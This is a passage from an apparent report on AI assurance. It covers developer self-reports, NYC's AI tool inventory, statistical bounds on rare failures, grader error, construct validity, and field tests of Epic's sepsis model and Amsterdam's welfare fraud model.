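Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have companies disclose information privately. A confidential report can be more candid than a public one and may be enough for a regulator, but it doesn't help a hospital or school decide whether to buy the product.

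### New York City's list of its own AI tools

Organisations that use AI also report on themselves, and their lists of the systems they use may be incomplete. If an agency doesn't report a tool, nobody will think of testing it.

In 2023 the New York state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City agencies had governed their AI between 2019 and 2022. Officials at the city's Department of Buildings said it had no AI policies because it did not use AI. But according to Forum, a local newspaper, the department let inspectors use AI tools to look for defects in the facades of taller buildings, in addition to any hands-on inspection, and did not require them to report it. The officials' statement may have been true of the department's own staff, but it left out a use of AI that bears directly on public safety.

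A follow-up audit by DiNapoli's office, dated 27 August 2026, found that the city had only partially implemented each of the three recommendations from 2023. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still has no complete inventory of its AI tools and relies on agencies to say what they use. Some risk assessments are done on a "consultative or voluntary basis". Smart Cities Dive adds that agencies were not reporting clearly to the city's technology office or to the public, and that there was still no agreed definition of AI. Without one, two agencies with the same software could honestly disagree about whether it counts as AI.

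The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That increase could reflect fuller reporting or simply more use of AI, and nobody knows how many tools are missing from the report. An outsider could get a better idea by comparing an agency's list with its purchasing records and software licences, and by asking contractors what they use, which would have turned up the facade inspectors' tools. New laws require the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to examine these tools and handle public complaints. The city has budgeted six positions for the office, but Route Fifty reported after the audit that the city had announced nothing further about its work.

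### The case for self-reports

Self-reports still have value because developers know their systems better than anyone else does. They can see the training data, the failed experiments and how their own staff use a model before release. An outsider with two weeks and an API key might miss what an engineer noticed months ago. Much of the evidence against Anthropic's argument came from Anthropic itself, which published the unfavourable test score and gave METR the survey questions. METR would have had much less to criticise if Anthropic had published only a paragraph of reassurance.

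Some details should stay private. A full set of questions about making biological weapons could help an attacker, and the answers to any test published in full can leak into the training data of later models. But these risks justify less secrecy than developers sometimes suppose. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can publish one sample question, with the dangerous parts removed, and keep the rest private. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold a sensitive detail and still get credit if a third party attests to it.

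Publishing a claim also puts it on record, so later evidence can contradict it. For example, a developer can publish a forecast of how often a model will misbehave, and others can compare it with what happens after release. This is probably the best argument for self-reports, and an episode at Anthropic shows both its strength and its limits.

In its February report, Anthropic listed filters that block dangerous requests among its protections against the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". In August it disclosed a gap in the filters that it had not noticed for eleven months, and it raised that risk rating, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web reported that the gap involved 133 million conversations with contractors, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats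 with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic publicly corrected its own record, which is what publishing claims is supposed to encourage. But Anthropic knew the system best and still missed the problem for most of a year, and no outside reader could have found it during that time. No one arranged an independent check of the August report either. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review but had not done so.

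A self-report is a good source for what a developer tested and what it believes. Readers can usually take an admission of a fault at face value, because the developer had little to gain from making it. A reassuring conclusion needs more support, especially when it rests on documents that only the developer has seen.

### Questions to put to a self-report

An assurer can answer some of these questions from the published text and should send the rest to the developer. If the developer refuses to answer, the assurance report should say so and should not treat the missing evidence as favourable, although a refusal doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

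- Which tests did you run or plan but leave out of the report, and why?
- Who designed, ran and marked each test, and who paid them?
- Which version of the model did you test, with which tools and safeguards, and how many attempts did it get at each task?
- Did you change the standard format of any test, and could the change have made it too easy or too hard to reveal a difference?
- How do human experts and the previous model score on the same version of the test?
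- How did you check whether the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data?
- Which result would have changed your conclusion, and did you write that down before you saw the results?
- Has the model crossed any threshold that you set earlier, and what did you do about it?
- For each survey, can we see the exact questions, the answer options, the original answers and every answer that changed after a follow-up?
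- How did you count missing, unclear or withdrawn responses?
- Which single piece of evidence does the conclusion depend on most, and would the conclusion survive without it?
- Did anyone inside the organisation disagree with the conclusion, and on what grounds?
- What have you withheld, for what reason, and which outsider has seen it?
- For a list of AI systems, what definition of AI did you use, does the list include contractors' tools, and what records did you check it against?
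- Which claims in your previous report turned out to be wrong, and who discovered the errors?

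## Working out what a test result proves

Once an assurer knows how a developer ran a test, they need to work out how strong a claim the result supports. The arithmetic is simple, but people often skip it, especially when a system has passed every test.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure. Its true failure rate, $p$, could still be above zero, because a system that rarely fails can get through 1,000 tests by luck. The chance of passing one test is $1-p$, so the chance of passing $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which a clean run would be only 5% likely, and to reject anything higher:

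$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 1,000 tests, $0.05^{1/1000}$ is about 0.997, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

The real rate may be far lower than this bound, so the bound is not an estimate. It also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.3%, because that chance depends partly on how reliable the system seemed before testing.

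When a test does find failures, the same reasoning gives a larger number to divide by $n$, as long as failures are a small share of the tests:

| Failures found | Upper bound | With 1,000 tests | With 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.30% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.47% | 0.047% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.63% | 0.063% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1.05% | 0.105% |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1.70% | 0.170% |

The supplier of the refund chatbot in the first section found 10 wrong answers in 2,000. The figure to compare with the claim of at most 1% is the bound, which is 17/2,000, or 0.85%, so the result supports the claim. Thirteen wrong answers would not have supported it, because the bound would have been just over 1%, even though the observed rate would have been only 0.65%.

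### Failures too rare for the sample

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0000001)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

To have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in one in 10 million conversations, a sample needs about 30 million conversations (the earlier rule, rearranged as $n \approx 3/p$). At one minute per conversation, a person would need 500,000 hours to check them all, or nearly 280 years of full-time work.

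Failures this rare still matter because people use the most popular systems so heavily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts typical test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed language models process every day. At a billion queries a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million queries would happen about 100 times daily.

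### Lessons from aircraft software and driverless cars

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before chatbots. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

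Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them fast. If a system gets one input a day in real use and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. Many AI systems are more like this than like flight controls, since a developer can run thousands of conversations at once. But testers must also decide whether each answer is correct, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes much longer than producing the answer, as it certainly does for a page of medical advice.

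In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long software that has never failed is likely to keep working. Someone who starts with no idea of its reliability, and then sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failing, should put the chance of another $t$ failure-free hours at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If $t$ equals $t_0$, the answer is one half. If we count tests instead of hours, then after 1,000 clean tests there is roughly an even chance that the next 1,000 will include a failure. The chance that the next million will all be clean is about 0.1%.

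Assurers usually know something before they test, perhaps that the design is simple or that the developer has a good record. Littlewood and Strigini showed that this helps less than one might hope. To conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that the software will probably run for a million, an assurer must more or less believe it before testing. For a developer's record, the expected chance of another success after $n$ successes in $n$ attempts is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five good releases out of five, the expected chance that the next is good is therefore 6/7, or about 86%. Even that figure assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones.

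Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

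Testing takes far more miles if the cars don't drive perfectly. To measure the death rate to within 20%, testers would need to see about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of showing that the cars were 20% safer than people, they would need 11 billion miles. The mileage also depends on the standard of proof. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the 275 million miles needed for perfect driving to about 64 million.

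More frequent harms are much easier to test for. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate was no worse than for human drivers. An AI assurer can likewise get good evidence about common errors long before getting any about disasters. But good results on common errors don't prove that disasters are unlikely, because the rare failures may have different causes.

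For the rarest and worst failures, testing alone cannot show whether a system is safe enough to release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) argues that releasing driverless cars early might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but a crash could turn the public against them. Kalra and Paddock proposed pilot schemes, simulation and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives.

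Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argued that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Some people had taken the 1993 papers to mean that this limit was a fixed number. Faster computers had already made enormous simulated tests possible. With such tests, the main doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that judges the answers is correct.

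They were also astonished that engineers still did not agree on what following the widely used safety standard IEC 61508 proves about a system's reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard itself recognises that statistical tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to get more information out of each test query. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so one refusal doesn't show that it will always refuse. They measured each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording pass or fail. For many queries this probability was small but above zero. They could often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to words, without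 generating thousands of answers.

They then looked at the worst queries. In a larger sample the worst query is usually worse, and they found that this growth follows a regular curve. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches, then roughly

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fitted to the ten worst queries in the test. Here is an invented example. The worst query in 100 succeeds once in 100 million attempts ($10^{-8}$), and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will succeed once in 100 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 10. A test of 1,000 queries might find no failure at all and still give a warning.

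To check the method, the team generated queries asking Anthropic's models for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries.

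This is a real improvement on counting failures, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a dangerous behaviour, and some forecasts were off by much more. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. Each forecast depends on ten queries, so a different test set could give a noticeably different result. In most of the experiments, the team measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is only a proxy for useful instructions.

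The method also requires test queries that resemble real ones. One way to get them is to start from real traffic, as OpenAI has done in its forecasts from past conversations (covered in a later section).

### The assumptions behind the figures

All these calculations, including the 3/n rule, assume that the tests are independent, that the system stays the same, that the mix of inputs in real use matches the mix in the test, and that nobody is trying to make the system fail. In practice, at least one of these assumptions is usually false.

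Tests are not independent when many of them are variations on a few questions. A set of 1,000 questions may contain 50 questions in 20 wordings each. If all the wordings of a question pass or fail together, the set counts as only 50 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures rises from 0.3% to 5.8%. If the results for different wordings agree less closely, statisticians divide the number of tests, $n$, by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of wordings per question and $\rho$ runs from 0 (unrelated results) to 1 (identical results). With $\rho$ at 0.5, the 1,000 questions count as about 95 and the bound is 3.1%.

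A similar problem affects safeguards. Experiments found that having separate teams write the same program, so that one version could catch another's mistakes, helped much less than engineers had hoped. The engineers had expected the versions to fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explained that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the other is more likely to fail too. An AI model that checks another model's answers probably has the same weakness. If so, multiplying the two error rates would make the pair look safer than it is.

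The system changes whenever the developer updates the model, rewrites its instructions or repairs a fault. People often misread test results after a repair. Suppose a developer finds three failures in 1,000 tests, fixes them, repeats the same tests and reports no failures. The 0.3% bound does not apply, because the developer adjusted the system to those questions. The fix may also have introduced a new fault, and as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. The developer needs new questions to find out whether the repaired system is better.

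An accurate test result can give a wrong forecast if the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the refund chatbot gets 3% of disputes and 0.2% of simple questions wrong. If disputes make up 10% of the test, the overall error rate is 0.48%. If they make up 40% of customers' questions, the rate is 1.32%, which breaks the supplier's promise even though the chatbot is no worse. It is worth asking for separate results for each type of question, because an assurer who has them can redo this calculation for any mix.

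A failure rate is almost meaningless when there is an adversary. Ordinary users will rarely trigger a weakness that affects one input in 10 million, but an attacker who finds that input can use it repeatedly and share it. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who did not adapt to the model's replies. For attackers who do adapt, a better measure is the time and skill needed to find a weakness.

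### When the grader makes mistakes

The calculations so far work only if someone can recognise a failure. With millions of replies, the grader is usually another AI model, and even a very accurate one can give misleading results when failures are rare.

Suppose five out of 100,000 replies are harmful. The grader catches 90% of harmful replies (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

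| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | 4.5 |
| Harmless | 99,995 | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 104.5 |

Only 4.5 of the 104.5 flags, or about 4%, mark replies that are actually harmful. A company that reported every flag as a failure would overstate the prevalence of harmful replies by a factor of about 21.

In theory the company can correct for this:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

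With the exact error rates, the formula gives 5 per 100,000. If the company believed its false-positive rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the formula would give 16 per 100,000, and if it believed the rate was 0.11%, the result would be negative. Few companies know their grader's false-positive rate to a hundredth of a percentage point, so it is safer to have people read all the flagged replies, which would take an afternoon for about 105 of them.

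Reading the flags won't reveal the failures that the grader missed, so testers can hide known failures among the replies and measure the share that the grader finds (its sensitivity). Missed failures also weaken a clean result, because the upper bound becomes $3/(n \times \text{sensitivity})$. The careless grader in the refund example counted 10 errors where a careful reader would have counted 60. If that grader reported no failures in 1,000 answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.8%.

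### How an average hides a failing group

A 99% pass rate can hide a group for whom the system fails half the time. If 2% of a chatbot's users write in Welsh, half of their answers are wrong and everyone else's are right, the overall failure rate is

$$0.02 \times 50\% + 0.98 \times 0\% = 1\%$$

In a random sample of 1,000 users, about 20 would write in Welsh and about 10 would get a wrong answer. Anyone who read the failures would probably notice the pattern. A sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including no Welsh speakers and a 37% chance of including no failures.

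Even a perfect result is weak evidence about a small group. If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% for users as a whole, but about 14% for Welsh speakers, who took only 20 or so of the tests. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 tests in Welsh. A random sample would need 15,000 users to include 300 Welsh speakers, so it is far more efficient to recruit them deliberately and weight their results correctly in the overall figure.

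If an assurer calculates a separate 95% bound for each of 20 groups, about one could be too low by chance, so a surprising result for one group is worth testing again. The assurer also has to know which group each person belongs to. Missing demographic data makes this difficult in New York City's audits of hiring tools, as a later section explains.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

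A test result can be statistically sound even when the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure, such as "reasoning" or "safety". Researchers can't measure these qualities directly, as they can a person's height, so they have to infer them from performance on particular tasks.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, examined how well designers had addressed construct validity, the degree to which a benchmark measures the quality it claims to measure. If a benchmark of "intelligence" has low construct validity, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. The review warns that low construct validity can lead to unsupported scientific claims and poor policy, and it includes a checklist for designers.

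One way to check what a test measures is to compare its scores with those from other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 are all supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, so a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). Their scores should also agree more closely with each other than with scores for a different ability, such as translation (discriminant validity). If maths scores track translation scores just as closely, the tests may only be measuring how large or recent a model is.

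The simplest mathematical version of this idea, the latent factor model, treats a model's score on each test as a shared ability plus something specific to that test:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \lambda_j \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the ability of model $i$, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly test $j$ depends on that ability, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else, including luck and measurement error. A test with a small $\lambda$ measures the ability poorly, even if the test is named after it.

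A model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short at a job. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the top two models on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from benchmark results. Epoch gave these two and four other models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

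Epoch's staff had described the likely reasons a month earlier. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. Epoch's own tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and the model has to gather the context itself. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

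A single index can also hide differences between abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A company that used the overall score to choose a model for programming work would have picked the wrong one.

An overall ranking on professional tasks can hide a model's weakness in a particular field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but judged it bad at software engineering. Tests of this kind also differ in where their tasks come from. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes one benchmark that takes its tasks from real projects and two that use tasks devised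 by experts.

The same model can get very different scores on the same test. EconoTimes (2026) gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for connecting models to the test and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score. Either score might be the right one for a buyer, depending on which setup is closer to the product on sale.

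A buyer whose work resembles none of these tests can have its own staff mark a model's attempts at tasks they have already done. This resolves much of the doubt about construct validity, but the sample will usually be small. If a law firm tested a model on 50 past tasks and found no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%.

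## Testing in the place of use: hospitals, public offices and ordinary users

A buyer learns more from testing a model on the organisation's past cases than from a benchmark, but nobody acts on the model's answers in such a test. The system's performance can change once people rely on it, and the right kind of test depends on why it changes.

Patients and their records often differ from one place to another. A hospital that takes complicated referrals has sicker patients than a community hospital, and its staff may order blood tests later or record the same illness differently. A model that depends on a blood count is of little use for a patient whose count hasn't arrived.

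A new tool also changes the work around it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot in a hospital's online appointment system helps patients describe their symptoms before a visit. The researchers reasoned that patients might explain themselves better, but that they might also arrive with advice favouring diagnostic tests over medication, because the chatbot's training makes it cautious about drugs. This would change the consultation with the doctor, and checking only the chatbot's answers would not reveal the change.

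People also respond to a system's output in ways its developer didn't plan for. Nurses who have dealt with dozens of false alarms may stop reading the alerts, while other staff accept whatever is on the screen without checking it (automation bias). Patients at home aren't trained to weigh one possible diagnosis against another. *What's the Difference?* (2026) points out that this leaves them few independent grounds for checking what a chatbot recommends.

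The outcomes can be hard to observe too. A wrongly refused benefit may come to light only after months of appeals. If an office investigates only the applications that a model flags, it learns nothing about mistakes among the rest. The system can also change the outcome that testers use to judge it. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early enough to prevent sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the records will show a false alarm. But if the hospital's definition of sepsis depends partly on whether a doctor ordered antibiotics, an alert can look correct because it prompted the order.

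### Choosing a field test

An assurer has four main designs to choose from and can use several in turn.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation: run the system on records from places or periods that its developer did not use | Accuracy on other people's records | Whether live data arrive in time, and what staff would do with the output | Getting the records and agreeing on the right answers |
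| Silent running: run it on live cases but hide the output | Accuracy on new cases, missing data, delays, number of alerts | Any effect on decisions or outcomes | Weeks or months of work before anyone benefits |
| Limited pilot: let a small number of staff or users rely on it | How people respond, changes in workload, common harms | Rare harms, and how things would have gone without the system | The people in the pilot bear its errors |
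| Randomised trial: let chance decide who gets the system | Whether it improves decisions or outcomes | Whether the result holds elsewhere or after an update | Money, time and a large number of participants |

The cheaper study designs normally come first. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends external validation, then silent running, then early studies of how clinicians use the tool, and then a randomised trial. An assurer who goes straight to a pilot may use up most of the pilot finding out that half the records lack data the model needs.

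Silent running is often the easiest design to get approved. In an NHS evaluation of AI that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays, neither radiologists nor other clinicians could see the output, and the team reviewed it afterwards. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hiding the output let hospital governance teams approve the work as a service evaluation, and the results helped the team choose settings and prepare a safety case. But *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that a silent run can't directly show that a tool saves time, because nobody is using it.

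There is also no agreed way to run a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found huge variation in how hospitals run these trials and what they measure. A supplier's statement that its product has "passed a silent trial" therefore means little without the trial's protocol.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7% of those stays.

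The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of all patients. In 1,000 stays with 70 cases of sepsis, staff would have received alerts for about 180 patients. About 23 of those patients would have had sepsis, and the model would have missed the other 47 cases.

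Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. The researchers used diagnostic criteria from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Medicare, while Epic's definition relied on sepsis-related treatment and care, according to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise. Both AUCs could therefore be correct, but the hospital needed the one whose definition of sepsis matched when its doctors would want a warning.

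The model's performance varied across several external validations, so Michigan's result does not show how it performed everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, starting when each system adopted it. To compare the four, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

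| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score (0–100) that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The old version, which ran silently beside the new one, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version performed better at every site and every threshold. Its results broadly agree with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, so in this case independent field testing confirmed the developer's claim.

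A hospital still couldn't rely on another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases. Following Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory (bottom row of the table). Staff would also have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

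The new model's alerts were live during the study, so they may have prompted the antibiotics and cultures that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would have made the model look more accurate and may have biased the comparison against the old version, whose alerts nobody saw. Sepsis rates stayed close to past levels, which suggests the effect was small. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. They also did not measure whether the new model saved lives.

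The 2021 findings remained relevant in August 2025, when Epic reported that more than 100 organizations still used the old version, while 95 health organizations, with 731 hospitals, used the new one.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Between 2019 and 2023 Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, so a wrong flag does harm even if the applicant eventually gets the money.

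Journalists later examined the code and results. Their methods and findings appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

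The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets, and left out gender, nationality and age. Before anyone relied on the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

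The city had decided to judge fairness by the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. Another reasonable measure pointed the other way. When the model flagged a Dutch applicant it was wrong 39.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a non-Dutch applicant. The two measures are connected:

$$\text{share of group wrongly flagged} = \text{share flagged} \times \text{share of flags that are wrong}$$

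The model flagged 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.6% of Dutch applicants. Multiplying these rates by 33.3% and 39.6% respectively gives 17.7% and 13.7%. As long as the model flags one group more often, the groups cannot be equal on both the measure that gave 33.3% and 39.6% and the one that gave 17.7% and 13.7%. An assurer should therefore get the choice of measure in writing before seeing any results.

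To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, cases of non-Western applicants who had made real errors counted for less, and similar cases of Western applicants counted for more. The bias almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The consultancy Deloitte and several public bodies gave their approval, but a council of benefit recipients and advocates argued that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

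*Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the tool in the Dutch Algorithm Register, promised fairer treatment on almost all sensitive characteristics and better judgments than those of staff. The live pilot in summer 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications and supported neither promise. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It led to more investigations than before and was no better at finding applications that deserved one. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. In September 2025 the register marked the tool as out of use but still listed its promised advantages.

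The excess of flags was probably due to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. Lighthouse Reports found no such simple reason for the reversed bias.

Chance may have contributed. Suppose the pilot had 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 18.3% of the women and 15% of the men. The women's rate would be 22% higher, a gap of 3.3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for that gap would run from just below zero to about seven points. These rates are invented, but they show that 1,600 applications may be too few to establish which way a model is biased. The project's manager wanted another year of testing and said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

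It is also unclear what the city could compare the pilot with. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, which made a direct comparison impossible. The register may explain the discrepancy, because it describes staff checking the model's flags, which is a safeguard for applicants but not an independent second screening.

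After ending the pilot, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The decision spared applicants from a model that might have been discriminating, but it didn't correct the bias in the existing process.

### Members of the public using chatbots

Hospitals and cities can train their staff, but the users of a health chatbot may have no training, and even a good model may not help them much. In a randomised study from Oxford, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group did not. A revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the models did well by themselves, but people using them were no better than the control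 group at choosing what to do next and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions.

The researchers traced the problem to the conversations, in which people gave the models incomplete information and had trouble using the suggestions they got back. Neither difficulty arises when a test gives the model a complete description of the patient. But the participants were deciding about imaginary illnesses, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or be too frightened to describe it well.

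Expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. With only 50 physicians, the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement.

Testing chatbots without recruiting anyone would be cheaper, but the results depend heavily on how the testers ask for the answer. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That figure came from 33 of 64 answers, all about variations on four patient descriptions. The original testers had made the model choose one of four letters and had not let it ask clarifying questions.

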